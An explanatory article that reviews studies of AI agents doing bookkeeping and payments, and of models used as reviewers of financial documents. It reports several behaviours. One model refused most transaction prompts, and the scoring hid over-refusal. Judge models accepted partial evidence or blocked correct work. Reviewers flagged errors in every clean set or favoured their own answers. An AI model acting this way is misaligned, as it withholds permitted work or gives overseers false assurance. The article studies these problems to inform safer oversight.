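That study recommends giving the tool a reference to the stored data so that the model doesn't have to copy it. The hotel already does this for four of its suppliers: the agent picks a name and the system looks up the IBAN. This prevents miscopied digits, which the check-digit test could catch, but the agent can still pick Maes Paints instead of Maes Print, and the test can't catch that because the IBAN of Maes Paints is valid. Comparing tax numbers, as the payment screen could have done for Northfield Timber, would restore some protection.

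There is less evidence on how often models invent identifiers. Models sometimes made up a figure in Li and Guo's tests, and they could do the same with an invoice number that is partly cut off in a scan. If the bakery numbers its invoices in sequence, a model that has seen earlier ones can guess a number that looks right and may belong to another invoice.

### An assistant with 827 checks

Wu's study of a personal assistant is the most detailed source of evidence from an agent in daily use. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks, and all of them passed in most of its 22 silent incidents. The silent periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

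In the longest incident, the operating system was blocking backups to an external disk and several of the tools Wu used to look for the cause. The blocked tools returned nothing, and the system recorded their empty output as normal. A check gives false reassurance when its result is the same whether it found no problem or couldn't look for one, as with the two zero balances at the law firm in *APEX-Accounting*.

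In another incident, the tests gave a program headings in a format that the rest of the system never produced. All 12 tests passed, but the user received three messages instead of four. The program and its tests relied on the same wrong assumption, so comparing them could not reveal it.

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see what the 827 checks could have done. The checks that existed beforehand would have prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought of checking the thing that went wrong. Checks that Wu added afterwards would stop 13 of the 15 from happening again.

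People caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest seemed shallow or that an expected analysis had not arrived. The share may be high because this system's operator was unusually attentive. Wu classified the incidents with the help of the AI model that had co-written the incident reports, and no independent person checked the classification. The study also omits failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended.

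The result also may not apply to bookkeeping. A missing digest is easy to notice, but a hotel manager reading a list of payments has no reason to question €1,980 for a boiler repair.

### A town whose accounts always reconciled

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, 100 agents worked, traded and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks. The two tests of money never failed, even though one of them, the test of the town's total, ran 41,328 times.

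Another comparison did fail. The researchers' two counts of the tokens the models used disagreed in all 18 runs with gpt-oss-20b and in none of the 73 runs with Qwen3.8-27B. They disagreed because one count included malformed replies and the other did not. The difference was harmless, but somebody had to explain it, as a bookkeeper has to explain a difference between the books and the bank statement.

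The agents' accounts reconciled even when their behaviour was odd. When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages barely changed. Agents given 5,000 rupees still had 96.7% of it almost two weeks later. Agents' invitations to talk failed at least 94% of the time, usually because they were already in too many conversations. In one run the system returned a message saying so 3,894 times, and the agents kept trying.

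The researchers don't claim that the agents were irrational, and they chose to limit the conversations when they designed the experiment. But no check on money could have shown any of this, because every payment was real and correctly recorded. Similarly, the hotel's agent could keep perfect accounts while ordering far too much wine.

### Seven rules for an agent that moves money

*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes a system in which a language model moves cryptocurrency at a user's request. The system has seven rules meant to ensure that each request leads either to no transaction or to exactly the transaction the system showed the user, carried out once. In an ablation, Yin switched off each rule in turn to see what it contributed.

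| Rule | What it prevents | Result with the rule switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing until the user has confirmed a preview | A transaction nobody has seen | 5 to 8 passes out of 20 |
| Check the balance just before sending | A transaction the account can't cover | Pass rate changed by less than 4 points |
| If the outcome is unclear, report it as uncertain and not as failed | A needless second attempt | 5 to 8 passes out of 20 |
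| Don't report success until the transaction is visible on the blockchain | A false report of success | Pass rate changed by less than 4 points |
| Limit what each automated caller may do | A transaction the caller has no right to make | 5 to 8 passes out of 20 |
| Don't retry until the blockchain shows that the first attempt had no effect | A duplicate caused by the agent | 0 passes out of 20 |
| Answer a repeated request with the earlier reply | A duplicate caused by the network | 0 passes out of 20 |

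With the rules on, all five rows scored out of 20 had 20 passes. The same person wrote the rules and the programs that tested them, so these results mostly confirm that each piece of code works as intended. For the other two rules, Yin ran the whole agent on 60 prompts designed to cause mistakes. Switching off the balance check made little difference, partly because the agent could also look up balances itself.

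The rules against duplicates respond to a real loss. A system wrongly reported that a transaction had failed, the agent tried again, and the user exchanged 200 USDT, a stablecoin, twice. The same sequence led the hotel to pay Peeters Laundry twice. The last rule works only for 30 seconds, because the system keeps a record of each request for that long and treats any later copy as new.

Yin also compared the full set of rules with the same models working without them.

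| Model | Prompts passed with the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 81.7% | 10.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed | 86.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 60.0% | 56.7% |

The rules made little difference to the Gemini model because it declined to make a transaction in 46 of the 60 prompts even without them. Yin concludes that a test on a single model can make a set of safety rules look as good or as bad as one likes. The scores also favour caution, because any refusal or request for clarification counts as a pass when a prompt should not lead to a transaction, and Yin did not measure how often the system refuses ordinary requests. The figures without the rules record only whether a model tried to make a transaction in its first reply, not what it would have done next. Yin has not published the prompts or the results, so others cannot check them.

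As Yin acknowledges, the rules do not catch one kind of error. If the agent misunderstands the request, the system will carry out the wrong transaction exactly once. A user who asked to send one unit can spot the mistake when the preview shows ten. An agent running unattended on a schedule sends the ten, as long as it has permission to make transfers. At the hotel, Maes Paints and the misread €1,980 would get through in the same way unless somebody compared the preview with the invoice.

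A correct rule can also be coded incorrectly. Some programs passed the user's confirmation setting as the text "false", and Yin's software treated any text as true, so it accepted unconfirmed requests as confirmed until Yin fixed the bug.

### Can a model replace the auditor?

Four of the hotel's eight errors show up only when the bookkeeper reads the invoices. Her time is expensive, so a company might have a second language model read them instead. Recent tests of models as reviewers give some idea of how well that would work.

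In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) changed one figure in some copies of the financial statements of 43 large American companies, then asked models whether each set was consistent. Fourteen models completed the test, which had 43 clean sets and 62 with an error. Nine of them reported errors in at least 95% of the clean sets, and seven of those nine reported errors in every set. Those seven flagged all 62 sets with an error, but their answers did not distinguish them from the clean sets.

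The models' arithmetic was usually right. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged a mismatch with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified statement had left out the other assets that made up the difference. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, because it listed sums to check without warning that some items might be missing.

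Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms. But some of the altered figures had decimals that stood out among whole numbers, and when Panda rounded them, Sonnet 4 found 79% of the errors. Two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, reported errors in every set, so a company can't assume that a newer version will review as well as the one it tested.

Panda also wrote a conventional program that checked 15 relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. It raised no false alarms on the clean statements but found only 52.8% of the errors in a larger set of 1,942. When Panda added relationships that hold only if the statement lists every item, the program found all the errors but also rejected all the clean statements.

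None of these tests covers errors that balance, because each planted error changed a single figure and so could break its relationship with the others. WorldCom's false entries changed assets and profit together, so the statements stayed consistent. Panda notes that real fraud usually involves coordinated changes of this kind.

He, Gu and colleagues (2026) come a little closer in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* They planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, such as research reports and contracts. Some were contradictions, such as growth of 10.9% in the text but 5.7% in a table. Others were wrong technical terms, which may contradict nothing else in the document and so resemble a wrong expense category. A reviewer had to pick out the sentence and name the type of error. The table shows the results for errors that required reasoning, such as contradictions.

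| Reviewer | Share of errors found | Share of reports that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 41% |
| People | 44% | 85% |

For every 100 such errors, GPT-4o would find 57 and make about 144 wrong reports, while people would find 44 and make about 8. Some of the wrong reports may have identified the right sentence but the wrong type of error. GPT-4o found 52% of errors of financial knowledge, such as wrong terms, and people found 45%, but 85% of people's reports were correct, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's.

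He and colleagues ran these tests in May 2025, and today's models are much stronger. The tests may also have favoured GPT-4o, which wrote the planted errors and screened them before human experts reviewed them. The researchers left out balance sheets and income statements because errors in them often come from the underlying data, and checking them can require extensive historical records. A reviewer would need the same records to find most errors that leave the books balanced.

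How a company uses the second model probably matters as much as which model it chooses. If the company shows the model the agent's row and asks whether the row is right, the model may just agree. In tests by Dip and colleagues, a judge that saw the same plausible number as the agent blocked very few wrong answers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* describes how model judges commonly accept partial evidence as full proof and demand things the instructions never required. The first mistake would let a wrong payment through, and the second would hold up a correct one.

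A safer method follows the practice of punched-card departments. A second model, preferably from another developer, reads the invoice and writes its own row without seeing the agent's, and an ordinary program flags any differences between the two. This should catch most random misreadings, but it wouldn't catch a mistake that both models make.

A company can test whether its reviewer shares its agent's mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested, on medical images, whether models accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. The comparison is necessary because a lenient reviewer accepts many wrong answers, whoever wrote them. The hotel could run the same test by giving its reviewer a few dozen old invoices, some with errors its agent had made and some with errors other models had made.

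The scoring method also affects the result of such a test. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which models build a system that compares 60 supplier invoices with agreed terms and flags those that a person should review. The share of faulty invoices that the system catches counts for 30% of the score, because missing one is the costly mistake. The share of flagged invoices that are actually faulty counts for another 30%. If half the invoices were faulty, a system that flagged all 60 would score 45% without identifying what was wrong with any of them.

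An agent can compare documents carefully and still approve a payment that the company's rules forbid. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent handling a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The agent found that the supplier was approved and the amount matched the purchase order. But company policy required the purchasing department to review any invoice over $25,000, and the agent's written instructions still gave an older limit of $50,000. The database also showed that the supplier needed a review and that the purchasing department had not yet given its approval, but the agent's instructions didn't include checking those fields. A second model or a new employee with the same instructions could easily make the same mistake.
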